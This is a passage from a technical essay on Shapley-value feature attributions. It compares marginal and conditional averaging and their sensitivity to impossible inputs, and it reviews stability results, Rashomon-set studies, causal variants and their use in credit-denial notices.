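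It is easy to find an h that doesn't. In an example from the same paper, X2 is a continuous function of X1 plus bounded noise, so all the data lie in a band and the rest of the plane is empty. Take a rectangle in the empty part, with X1 between a and b and X2 between c and d, and let h be 1 inside it and 0 everywhere else. Since h is zero on real rows, v(∅) and v({1,2}) are both zero. If we hold X1 at a value between a and b, the pasted X2 lands in the rectangle with probability P(c < X2 < d), and the reverse holds for X2. Hence

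φ1 = −φ2 = ½[P(c < X2 < d) · 1(a < x1 < b) − P(a < X1 < b) · 1(c < x2 < d)],

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

We can do the same in the running example by adding 100 to the model's output wherever X1 is between −3 and −1 and X2 = 1. No real row is affected, but most attributions change:

| Real rows | Share of rows | Change in φ1 | Change in φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
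| X1 between −3 and −1 | 16% | +25 | −25 |
| X1 positive | 50% | −7.9 | +7.9 |
| All others | 34% | 0 | 0 |

The rows with positive X1 may be far from the altered region. Their attributions still change because they have X2 = 1, and marginal averaging combines that value with every X1 in the background data.

### Nearly equal predictions

Even when P̃ reaches no impossible inputs, models with nearly identical predictions can have very different attributions. The last part of the theorem gives a condition under which this happens. Let A be a set of values for one feature and B a set of values for another, and consider

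[P(A) P(B) / P(A and B)] × [P(A) + P(B)].

The first factor is how many times more often the combination occurs among pasted pairs than among real ones. The second factor is small if A and B are both rare, in which case even pasting rarely produces the combination. If the whole expression has no upper limit across choices of A and B, the attributions of these two features can change by any multiple of the change in predictions.

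This follows from changing a model's output by 1 wherever both A and B hold. The mean squared change in predictions is P(A and B). If this probability is very small, the mean squared change in each of the two attributions is about ¼P(A)P(B)[P(A) + P(B)]. Dividing this by the mean squared change in predictions gives a quarter of the expression above.

Jointly normal features meet this condition at any positive correlation. Let A be "X1 is between −1 and 0" and B be "X2 is above t". As t increases, A becomes rarer among real rows where B holds, but pasting still combines the two as if they were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, the expression is already above 1,000 for t = 1. To reach that level at a correlation of 0.25, t has to be about 14 standard deviations above the mean, so the theorem applies but has no practical importance for this choice of A and B.

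A second example in the paper shows the effect with very simple models. X1 and X2 both equal a hidden standard normal value plus a little independent noise, and X3 is independent of both. The models are

fα = (1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2 + x3,

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the model uses X1 and X2 equally, and at α = 1 it ignores X2. The marginal attributions are (1 + α)x1, (1 − α)x2 and x3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the predictions of these two models differ by about 0.07 (root mean square), but their attributions of X1 differ by about 1, and so do their attributions of X2. With noise of 0.01, the difference in predictions falls to 0.014 and the difference in attributions is still about 1.

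Each set of attributions is correct for its own model, because the models are additive and are different functions. For example, when X1 = 2, X2 = −2 and X3 = 0, one model returns 0 and the other returns 4, but no dataset of realistic size would contain such a row.

Attributions can also be much larger than the model's predictions. With noise of 0.01, the model 10(x1 − x2) has typical predictions of about 0.14. For a row with x1 = 1.50 and x2 = 1.49, it predicts 0.1, but the marginal attributions are +15 for x1 and −14.9 for x2. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that as the noise shrinks, the predictions of a suitably scaled model of this form approach zero while its attributions grow without limit.

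### The bound for conditional values

Conditional attributions can't do this. For two models f and g,

√E[Σ (φi(f) − φi(g))²] ≤ √E[(f(X) − g(X))²],

where both averages are over real rows. The change in the full list of conditional attributions is therefore never larger than the change in predictions. Every conditional v(S) is an average of predictions for real rows, and averaging can't increase a mean squared difference. In the example with fα, the conditional attributions of X1 and X2 are close to x1 and x2 for every α.

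*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) uses attributions to find the features that contribute most to a model's bias. It gives a similar pair of bounds, one under P for conditional values and one under P̃ for marginal values. It also warns that an algorithm that produces marginal attributions may not meet standard definitions of stability when features are dependent.

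The conditional bound limits the average change over all rows, so attributions for a few rows can still change a lot. Taufiq and colleagues consider two models that stay close on a region containing, say, 99% of the data but may differ by any amount elsewhere. They prove that this weaker condition doesn't guarantee a limit on how much the models' marginal or conditional values differ. The contrast between the two methods is clearest when models agree on all the data, because the models' conditional attributions are then identical while their marginal attributions can still differ.

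### Trained models

The theorem covers every function with finite variance on the pasted inputs, but training produces only a small subset of these functions. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore also trained models on simulated data. X1 and X2 were noisy functions of the same hidden value and had an almost linear relationship. X3 was independent of them, and the outcome was 3X2X3 plus a little noise. The true function does not depend on X1, so its marginal attribution to X1 is zero, and its attributions to X2 and X3 are each 1.5X2X3.

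In the first experiment, Miroshnikov and colleagues trained two boosted tree models, XGBoost and a standard gradient boosting machine, on the same 25,000 rows. They computed marginal Shapley values for 1,000 of these rows, with another 1,000 as background. The predictions had a typical size of 1.37 and differed between the models by 0.09 (root mean square). The attributions differed by 0.181 for X1, 0.186 for X2 and 0.051 for X3. For X1 and X2, the two dependent features, the attributions differed about twice as much as the predictions, which the conditional bound would rule out. The standard model relied heavily on X1, while XGBoost hardly used it, which Miroshnikov and colleagues explained by XGBoost's regularization, a penalty on complicated models.

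In the second experiment, they trained XGBoost with the same settings on five datasets that differed in how much noise X1 and X2 contained. They then compared each model with the true function on a mixture of all five kinds of data:

| Noise level in training | Distance in predictions | Distance in φ1 | Distance in φ2 | Distance in φ3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.036 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.035 |
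| 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.288 | 0.033 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.041 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.029 |

For X1 and X2, the distance in attributions was about 1 to 10 times the distance in predictions. All five models had similar prediction errors, so accuracy did not show which attributions were close to the true ones. The model whose attributions were closest to the true ones ranked third in prediction accuracy.

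Without noise, X1 and X2 carry exactly the same information, and the first model used them about equally. With the most noise, X1 was a slightly worse substitute for X2, which was apparently enough for the fifth model not to use X1.

These experiments are closer to the example with fα than to our models with attributions of ±100. The trees shifted weight between two near-duplicate features, and the attributions stayed within a plausible range. The simulated dependence was also deliberately extreme. When the same researchers trained two kinds of boosted trees on real records of credit card customers, the effect was still present but weaker. That dataset had 20 features and 27,000 training rows, and the two models were about equally accurate on new data. The attributions were a variant of Shapley values that first divides the credit among groups of related features. Miroshnikov and colleagues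 explain the smaller effect by the weaker dependence in the real data and the similarity of the two models.

### A model altered only where data are rare

Taufiq and colleagues tested the effect of changing a model only off the support of the data. They drew two normal features with a correlation of 0.85 and set the outcome equal to X1. The original model returned X1, so it gave X2 a marginal attribution of zero everywhere. The altered model returned X1 inside a region that held 99.9% of the data and X1 + 5X2 outside it. Both models had a test error of zero.

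X1 had the larger marginal attribution at all 500 test points for the original model, but X2 had the larger one at more than half of them for the altered model.

We can check one point by hand if we take the region to be the ellipse that contains 99.9% of the distribution. (Taufiq and colleagues estimated the region with a neural network.) Let both features equal 1. If we hold X1 at 1 and paste in X2 from other rows, about 15% of the inputs fall outside the ellipse, compared with 0.1% of real rows. Most of them have a strongly negative X2, which lowers v({1}) from 1 to −0.12. By the same calculation, v({2}) rises from 0 to 0.77. The attributions become

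φ1 = ½[1 − 0.77] + ½[−0.12 − 0] = 0.06

φ2 = ½[1 − (−0.12)] + ½[0.77 − 0] = 0.94.

For the original model they were 1 and 0.

Conditional values did not do well in this test either. Even for the original model, they ranked X2 first at more than 30% of the points, because X2 is informative about X1. Taufiq and colleagues' method, which leaves out pasted inputs outside the data region, ranked X2 first at about 4% of the points before the change and 10% after it.

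Adding 5X2 outside the data is a deliberate alteration, so this test shows how sensitive marginal values can be, but not how often trained models behave like this. Researchers have also shown that a dishonest developer could alter a model outside the data to hide its reliance on a sensitive feature from an audit.

### Measurements of disagreement since 2025

Researchers call a collection of about equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses describe the same events differently. Several recent studies measure how much attributions vary between models in such a set.

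The largest of them, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), covers four kinds of tree ensemble and logistic regression on 24 datasets. It compares attributions only on test rows for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. In 76.8% of comparisons, the models disagreed on at least one of the top three features. On census data, XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, whereas logistic regression's were education, sex and age.

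We can't read these figures as the size of the extrapolation effect, because other things also differed between the models:

- Two models that predict the same class can still have very different scores, such as probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. Different attributions are to be expected then.
- Logistic regression has no interactions between features on its own scale. It can disagree with a tree model that does have them, even if all the features are independent.
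- The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampling method, Kernel SHAP, for logistic regression. If TreeSHAP ran in its path-dependent version, the value functions were different too.

Thackshanaramana also argues that two tree models with the same predictions must end up with the same attributions as the data grow, because both approach the same function. This doesn't follow for marginal values with dependent features, because the models may approach the same function only on real rows, as with the five trees in our example.

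In support of the argument, the study reports that XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had identical attributions. But XGBoost uses all rows and columns by default, so changing the seed probably produced the same model each time. In another comparison, the correlation was below 0.5 for 10% of pairs of tree models and 34% of pairs of neural networks. Thackshanaramana says the networks were unstable because of their random starting points. Extrapolation may also contribute, since the networks in Hooker and Mentch's simulation gave similar predictions near the data but different ones elsewhere.

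*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), whose subtitle states that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, gives a short script for finding unstable rankings. The script trains 25 XGBoost models with different seeds and averages the size of each feature's attributions in each model. It flags a pair of features if the mean difference between their averages across the models is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The script leaves XGBoost's row and column sampling off, so users would have to turn it on to get 25 different models. Even with sampling on, a pair that narrowly avoids being flagged doesn't have a stable ranking. With 25 models, 1.96 standard errors is 0.39 standard deviations, so if the differences are roughly normal, about a third of the models would rank the two features in the opposite order.

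Some disagreement comes from the calculation rather than the model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared the effect of retraining a model with the effect of drawing a new background sample of 100 rows. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while resampling the background caused more on two datasets with about 45,000 rows. The attributions changed little in absolute terms, but they were often so close together that small changes reordered them. For one neural network that predicted credit problems, the top feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs, even though the model and the applicant were the same. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same background rows, and preferably many of them.

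Disagreement isn't always high. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that on a wine quality dataset, 27 models from two families had the same top feature for nearly every test input. The paper suggests that this dataset is simple and may contain few redundant features. By contrast, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that near-optimal models often had markedly different attributions when they predicted the same class. Including less accurate models hardly changed the level of disagreement, especially for images.

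It is also debatable whether disagreement is a fault. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should reveal the differences between models with similar predictions, to help people choose between them.

The conditional bound suggests a more direct way to measure the effect of dependence. If the features were independent, the bound would also apply to marginal values. So if the ratio of the distance in marginal attributions to the distance in predictions is well above 1, and sampling error is small, dependence between the features must be responsible. In the first experiment by Miroshnikov and colleagues, this ratio is about 2.9 for the three features together. We can't use the large studies to estimate the size of the effect in a typical application, because rank correlations on rows with the same predicted class don't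 provide such a ratio. We can't use the simulated experiments either, because their features were near-duplicates by design.

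## Whether attributions should depend on inputs that never occur

Some researchers see no fault in any of this. The spline and the trees return different outputs at (−2, 1), so they are different functions, and a method for explaining functions ought to treat them differently. Janzing and colleagues gave this defence its standard form in 2019. Its premises and conclusion are roughly these:

- An explanation of a model should describe the function that the model computes.
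- Setting an input to a value is an intervention on that function.
- Marginal averaging gives the function's mean output under that intervention.
- Attributions that depend on outputs for impossible inputs are therefore accurate, because the function really has those outputs.

### The do-operator

The link between marginal averaging and interventions is a piece of mathematics, and it holds. It uses the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which do(X1 = x1) means setting X1 from outside, as opposed to observing its value. Suppose a hidden common cause makes X1, X2 and X3 rise and fall together, and all three affect an outcome Y. If we observe a high X1, then X2 and X3 are probably high too, and the mean of Y in such cases mixes the effects of all three. If we set X1 ourselves, X2 and X3 stay as they were. The mean of Y is then

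E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = Σ E[Y | x1, x2, x3] P(x2, x3),

where the sum runs over all values of X2 and X3, and their weights don't depend on x1.

To apply this to a model, Janzing and colleagues split each feature in two. The true feature is a property of the applicant, and the input is the number that reaches the program. True features may influence one another in any way. Each input normally copies its true feature, and the inputs alone determine the output. An intervention on some inputs cuts them off from their true features, while the other inputs go on copying theirs and keep their usual joint distribution. Hence

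E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the marginal v(S). The attraction of this result is that nobody has to know how the true features cause one another.

In the running example, the outputs at (−2, 1) are what the models return when we apply do(X1 = −2) to a row with X2 = 1. On this view, the spline's attribution of +0.60 to X2 and the attribution of −1.10 from the tree that splits on X2 first are both correct, each for its own model.

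Researchers who use Pearl's formula on observed outcomes also need positivity, which means that every combination of values in the sum must have some chance of occurring. Otherwise there are no data from which to estimate that combination's term. Janzing and colleagues don't need positivity because f is a program that returns a number for any input. But for an impossible combination, that number comes from the form of the program, with no data behind it. The equation is still correct, but its correctness doesn't settle whether anyone should want the quantity it defines.

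### Which function, and whose intervention

"The function that the model computes" can mean f on every conceivable input or f only on the inputs that can occur. Training constrains f only on inputs that can occur, and deployment uses it only on those. Frye and colleagues point out that if the features always satisfy some equation, one can use it to rewrite the model without changing its predictions on the data. In the running example, X1 determines X2, and substituting for X2 in the spline gives X1 + 2max(X1, 0), a function of X1 alone. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that marginal values are highly sensitive to how a model behaves outside the data, which has nothing to do with what it learned from its training data.

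Off-support outputs sometimes matter, as a defender of marginal Shapley values can point out. A typing error or a broken sensor can give a deployed model the input (−2, 1), and then it matters a great deal whether the output is −6 or 0. But running the model at (−2, 1) shows this directly, and marginal averaging is a poor way to find out. It mixes off-support outputs with ordinary ones and returns one number per feature, and Frye and colleagues are right that this is not a controlled study of how a model depends on its inputs.

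The premise about interventions has a different weakness, which is that it depends on which variables we treat as the function's inputs. If the lender's software computes X2 from X1, people can set only X1, and setting it changes both columns. The function is then g(x1) = x1 + 2max(x1, 0), and X1 gets the whole −2.80. The do-operator argument applies equally to g and f, yet for f it gives −3.40 and +0.60. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar case with an engineered feature, X3 = X1X2. Marginal averaging holds X1 and X2 fixed and draws X3 from other rows, so X3 almost never equals X1X2.

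Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models, taking the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the correct attribution. In one test they repeatedly picked four features from smartphone motion data and predicted one from the other three. Marginal values came closer to this standard than conditional ones, but the tests can't settle the question because in a linear model the standard is the marginal value. By contrast, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating features as independent can give very wrong explanations even when the model is linear, because they take the conditional values as correct.

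Extrapolation does no harm in a linear model, so these two groups must also disagree about something else. Janzing and colleagues credit a feature for its effect in the formula, while Aas and colleagues credit it for the information it provides about the output.

### Averaging over real rows only

For the explicand (−2, 0), the comparison with TreeSHAP has already given the conditional v({1}) of −2 and v({2}) of −0.80. They lead to the attributions

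φ1 = ½[−2 − (−0.80)] + ½[−2 − 0.80] = −2.00

φ2 = ½[−2 − (−2)] + ½[−0.80 − 0.80] = −0.80.

The calculation uses only predictions for real rows, so the spline and all five finely split trees get these same two numbers. For the other explicands that we used before, the results are:

| Explicand | Prediction | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | −2 | −2.00 | −0.80 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
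| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | −0.10 | +0.80 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | +4.40 | +0.80 |

Neither of Rozenfeld's complaints about the spline applies any longer. The attribution of X2 depends only on the sign of X1, which is all that X2 records, and the attribution of X1, φ1, has slopes of 1 and 3, like the prediction. However, φ1 drops by 1.60 at the knot although the prediction doesn't jump, because an X1 value just above zero is low for a row with X2 = 1, while one just below zero is high for a row with X2 = 0.

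Frye and colleagues explain what conditional Shapley values measure. If a model's predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, the conditional v(S) is close to the probability of the outcome given only the features in S, which is also what a new model would learn from those features alone. They checked this on survey data in which ten yes/no features, mostly about other drugs, predict whether a person has used LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the one forest trained on all ten features, averaged over the data.

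This agreement is good evidence that conditional values measure how informative each feature is. It also weakens the case that they explain a particular model, since many other models would give nearly the same values.

In their second experiment, they trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output when only the recorded sex changed. The new network had the same test accuracy as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Its average marginal value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

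Frye and colleagues describe this as hiding the model's dependence on sex. Someone who holds the other view could say that the zero is correct, because the second network ignores the sex column. I think both descriptions are true, and which one matters depends on what a person wants to know. The zero correctly shows that the network doesn't read the column, but it doesn't show whether the network's predictions still vary with sex.

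### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The cost of conditional averaging is easiest to see in a linear model that uses only one of two correlated features, f = β2X2. With β1 = 0, the formula for correlated normal features in the first section gives the unused feature

φ1 = ½ρβ2x1.

With ρ = 0.8, β2 = 1 and both features equal to 2, the prediction is 2, and the feature the model ignores gets 0.80 of that 2. In the running example, X2 gets an attribution of −0.80 even though the tree splits only on X1.

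The usual argument for crediting a feature the program doesn't read is that the attribution measures information. Among real rows, learning that X2 = 0 lowers the expected prediction from 0.80 to −0.80, whether or not the program reads X2. Whether a program reads a column can also be a trivial detail, as the substitution in the spline showed. Kumar and colleagues connect this view with audits for proxies. In redlining, for instance, a lender can discriminate by neighbourhood without recording race, and an auditor would want race to show up in the attribution.

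In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Their model did not use body mass index, but conditional averaging still gave it a share of the attribution and reduced the other features' shares. They see this as useful for detecting bias, though they concede that checking correlations could also reveal a proxy.

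The shrinking is harder to defend. If a feature can get credit without being in the model, someone has to decide which features to include in the calculation. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the conditional attributions of the others. In the running example, adding a second copy of X2 changes X1's share from −2.00 to −1.73. Each copy of X2 gets −0.53, for a total of −1.07, compared with −0.80 when there was only one. As the number of copies grows, X1's share approaches −1.20. Marginal values don't change when one adds a column that the model ignores.

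Impossible inputs can't affect conditional values, but extrapolation to rare inputs still can, because a conditional average over a rare group consists only of rare rows. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) changed a census income model mainly where data are sparse and reduced the apparent importance of sex under both marginal and conditional averaging. They propose multiplying each output by the probability density of its input. This limits the influence of rare inputs, but the attributions no longer add up to the prediction minus a baseline.

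There is also the practical difficulty of estimating so many conditional distributions.

### Rozenfeld's case against conditional averaging

In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (September 2024), Rozenfeld calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed". Rozenfeld starts from causal versions of the Shapley value, which add features only in orders that put causes before their effects. With two features, one version assumes that X1 causes X2 and the other that X2 causes X1, and the average of the two is the ordinary conditional Shapley value. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional averaging assumes causation in both directions merely because the features are correlated.

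The algebra is correct but doesn't support so strong a conclusion. With two players, every Shapley value, including the marginal one, is the average of two arrival orders. Causation enters only if we read v({1}) as what would happen if we set X1. We can also read it as a forecast, which needs no causal assumption. A falling barometer, for example, lowers our expectation of a dry afternoon without causing the rain. Rozenfeld therefore has a good argument against treating conditional attributions as effects. Read as an effect, the −0.80 for X2 would be false, because the tree ignores X2 and changing it would not change the prediction.

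The paper also understates the problems with marginal averaging. Rozenfeld attributes them to sparse data or poor extrapolation, calls them "more of a practical nature", and expects at least partial remedies even for impossible combinations. That is reasonable for rare inputs, but more data can't help with impossible ones. We can't even call the spline's extrapolation to (−2, 1) poor, because there is no true value there that would make −6 worse than 0.

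Any remedy must therefore leave out or replace the impossible inputs, which changes the value function. Rozenfeld preferred the marginal average mainly because of the do-operator argument, which doesn't automatically apply to a different value function. Whether attributions should depend on impossible inputs is then a question of what we want to measure. Three months later, in the paper with the spline, Rozenfeld called the effects of extrapolation undesired and proposed separate calculations within regions of the data.

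### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data", and argue that the better choice depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses this slogan to introduce a comparison of the two on four prediction tasks from US census data.

They argue for marginal values using the example of a bank that has refused someone a loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from the lending site LendingClub, then ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value. Following each ranking, they reset up to ten features to their means, one at a time, and recorded the predicted log odds of default (the scale on which a logistic regression is additive). The predicted risk fell much faster with the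 marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

The experiment's result was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression, resetting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal attribution. Resetting features in order of their marginal attributions therefore lowers the log odds as fast as possible. The experiment illustrates what marginal values mean, but it isn't independent evidence that they help applicants. A real applicant also can't reset one feature while keeping everything related to it fixed.

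The case for conditional values comes from cancer biology and is a better test, because the genes that determined the response were known. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, which are zero for any gene the lasso happened to drop.

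An elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, offered a faster solution. Its marginal values did about as well as the lasso's conditional values and took seconds to compute, while the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. For a biologist, the choice of model can therefore matter as much as the choice between marginal and conditional averages.

All these models are additive, so impossible combinations of inputs don't distort the attributions in either experiment. The experiments show that people want different things from an attribution, but not that marginal values are safe for a forest or for a spline with an interaction. Calling marginal values "true to the model" is a weak defense when two models that make the same predictions for every possible applicant give X2 attributions of opposite signs.

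Kumar and colleagues are more pessimistic. They call the choice a catch-22 and doubt that Shapley values suit most of the purposes people use them for, such as deciding what to change. Their example has only one feature, so the two averages are the same. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x standard normal and a mean output of 0. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, and an attribution of +2. Since x is above average and its attribution is positive, the person might try to raise it further, but raising it to 2 would lower the score to 1.

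### What analysts made of the explanations

If the dispute is partly about usefulness, user studies are relevant. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of eight variants of Shapley values with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants made 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, including real card payments. For each case they saw a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Each participant saw different variants in random order without knowing which was which.

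The next table gives odds ratios with standard errors for three of the variants. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each variant with no explanation, while those for clarity compare it with the average explanation. The "joint-marginal" variant draws each left-out feature separately, which also breaks the dependence among those features.

| Variant | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
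| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.52 ± 0.19 | 1.20 ± 0.16 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.23 ± 0.14 | 1.58 ± 0.20 |

None of the variants, including the five that the table omits, reliably improved accuracy. Conditional values made participants more confident but not more accurate, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard as a serious risk. The joint-marginal variant ignores more of the dependence between features than ordinary marginal averaging does, yet participants found it clearest, so clarity is evidently not a sign that an explanation rests on realistic inputs.

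I wouldn't use these results to choose between marginal and conditional values. The two got practically the same clarity ratings, and deciding whether a payment is fraudulent doesn't test whether someone has understood the model. A neural network also approximated the attributions to save time. Its top feature matched the one from a slower reference calculation in 80% of cases for marginal values but only 63% for conditional ones, so participants often saw a rather inaccurate version of the conditional explanation.

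### Reasons for refusing credit

The notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants are a good test of which questions we can answer with each average. Suppose the running example is a credit score, X1 is the applicant's income relative to a cutoff, and X2 indicates whether the income is above that cutoff. The applicant scores −2, and the average score is 0.80.

| Average | Model | Income (X1) | Above cutoff (X2) |
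|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Spline | −3.40 | +0.60 |
| Marginal | Tree that splits on X2 first | −1.70 | −1.10 |
| Marginal | Tree that uses only X1 | −2.80 | 0 |
| Conditional | Any of the three | −2.00 | −0.80 |

A notice should name what the lender's model used. Conditional values would list the cutoff as a reason even if the lender's tree never split on it, whereas marginal values are zero for unused features. But under marginal values, being below the cutoff counts in the applicant's favour with the spline and against the applicant with the tree that splits on X2 first, although the two models would give every possible applicant the same score. The difference comes entirely from scores for people who can't exist, and I don't see how a lender could defend a reason that depends on those scores.

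Marginal values are therefore a sound basis for a notice if the score is a plain sum of points for each feature, or if the features that interact are independent. Otherwise, the lender should first check whether the stated reasons would stay the same if the model's outputs for impossible applicants changed.

A regulator may ask whether members of some group tend to get low scores. That question is about real applicants, and conditional Shapley values address it even if group membership is not an input to the model.

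The applicant probably wants to know what would raise the score, and neither average shows this. If income rises from −2 to 1, X2 also changes to 1, and the score rises from −2 to 3. The lender can find this out by running the model once, on an applicant who could exist.

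## Computing Shapley values separately within regions of the data

In the running example, marginal averaging produces impossible inputs only when it combines the explicand with a background row from the other side of zero. Rozenfeld proposes a "stratified" method that leaves those rows out. It divides the data into groups, or strata, by the value of one feature, and explains each prediction using only background rows from the explicand's own stratum. This removes every impossible input from the example, but it also removes the attribution of the feature that defines the strata. To restore that attribution, we have to decide which feature causes the other.

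### The spline in two strata

We split the data by X2 into a left stratum (X2 = 0) and a right stratum (X2 = 1). We keep the same model and change only the background rows.

On the left, the model is the straight line β0 + β1X1, and the mean of X1 is −2γ, or −0.80. X2 is 0 in every background row, so holding it changes nothing and it gets zero. X1 gets its coefficient times its distance from the stratum's mean:

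φ1 = β1(x1 + 2γ) = −2 + 0.80 = −1.20.

On the right, the same calculation gives (β1 + β12)(x1 − 2γ). The attribution of X1 now has the same slopes as the prediction, 1 and 3, and no longer includes the quarter that Rozenfeld objected to.

However, the −1.20 only accounts for the difference between the prediction of −2 and the left stratum's mean prediction of −0.80. The right stratum has a mean prediction of 2.39. Rozenfeld points out that a baseline that differs between strata needs its own explanation, because it hides an effect that belongs to one of the features. For our explicand, this effect is the stratum's mean minus the overall mean, −0.80 − 0.80 = −1.60. The last step of the method adds this shift to one of the attributions.

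If X1 determines X2, then X2 is redundant, so X1 gets the shift of −1.60 on top of its own −1.20, for a total of −2.80, and X2 gets 0. If instead X2 determines the sign of X1 but not its size, then X2 determines which stratum a row belongs to, so X2 gets the −1.60 and X1 gets −1.20.

| Explicand | Prediction | φ1, φ2 if X1 determines X2 | φ1, φ2 if X2 determines the sign of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
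| (−2, 0) | −2 | −2.80, 0 | −1.20, −1.60 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −1.30, 0 | +0.30, −1.60 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | +0.70, 0 | −0.89, +1.60 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | +5.20, 0 | +3.61, +1.60 |

The spline and all five finely split trees get the same attributions, as they did with conditional values. The attributions now depend on the choice of causal direction instead of on how each model extrapolates.

### Orderings that put causes first

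Causal knowledge can also enter through the order in which features arrive. Frye and colleagues, who introduced asymmetric Shapley values, use the conditional v but average only over the orders in which known causes arrive before their effects. With two features, a single order remains. If X1 causes X2,

φ1 = v({1}) − v(∅) = −2 − 0.80 = −2.80

φ2 = v({1,2}) − v({1}) = −2 − (−2) = 0.

If X2 causes X1,

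φ1 = v({1,2}) − v({2}) = −2 − (−0.80) = −1.20

φ2 = v({2}) − v(∅) = −0.80 − 0.80 = −1.60.

These are the stratified attributions. The agreement has a simple explanation, though Rozenfeld calls it remarkable because one method uses marginal averages and the other conditional ones. All the rows in the left stratum have X2 = 0, so their mean prediction is the conditional v({2}), and the shift is exactly v({2}) − v(∅). The agreement also fits Rozenfeld's earlier argument against conditional averaging, which exempted causal Shapley values because their choice of orders removes causal links that don't exist.

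When X1 is the cause, the match depends on X1 determining X2 completely. If X2 agreed with the sign of X1 in only 90% of rows, whatever the size of X1, the input (−2, 1) would be possible. The spline's conditional v({1}) would then be 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−6) = −2.40, and the asymmetric attribution of X2 would be +0.40. Splitting by X2 and moving the whole shift to X1 would still give X2 an attribution of zero. Splitting by the cause, X1, would give the correct +0.40.

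Both methods give up the symmetry axiom. Ordinary Shapley values split the interaction between two players equally, but here the feature that is added second gets all of it. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage when one feature completely determines another, because we may want to credit only the cause. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that a cause then gets no credit for its interaction with its effect. They propose treating causal links, rather than features, as the players.

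*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) shows how abruptly symmetry can be lost. In its example, the model returns 1 if two independent binary features differ and 0 if they are equal. When the prediction is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of ¼. Declaring X1 a cause of X2, even with zero effect, makes the asymmetric values jump to 0 for X1 and ½ for X2. The stratified method makes the same jump. The mean prediction is ½ in both strata of X1, so conditioning on X1 doesn't shift the mean and X1 gets 0.

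Heskes and colleagues prefer a version that keeps all the orders, and therefore symmetry, but changes v. Their v(S) is the mean prediction after we set the features in S in the real world, which alters their effects but not their causes. If X1 causes X2, setting X1 to −2 also makes X2 equal to 0, while setting X2 leaves X1 with its usual distribution. So v({1}) is the conditional value and v({2}) the marginal one, and the impossible inputs are back:

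| Method | φ1, φ2 if X1 causes X2 | φ1, φ2 if X2 causes X1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified or asymmetric, any of the models | −2.80, 0 | −1.20, −1.60 |
| Symmetric causal, spline | −2.40, −0.40 | −3.00, +0.20 |
| Symmetric causal, tree that splits on X2 first | −2.20, −0.60 | −1.50, −1.30 |

Rozenfeld cites both papers for causal Shapley values, but the equivalence holds only for the asymmetric kind.

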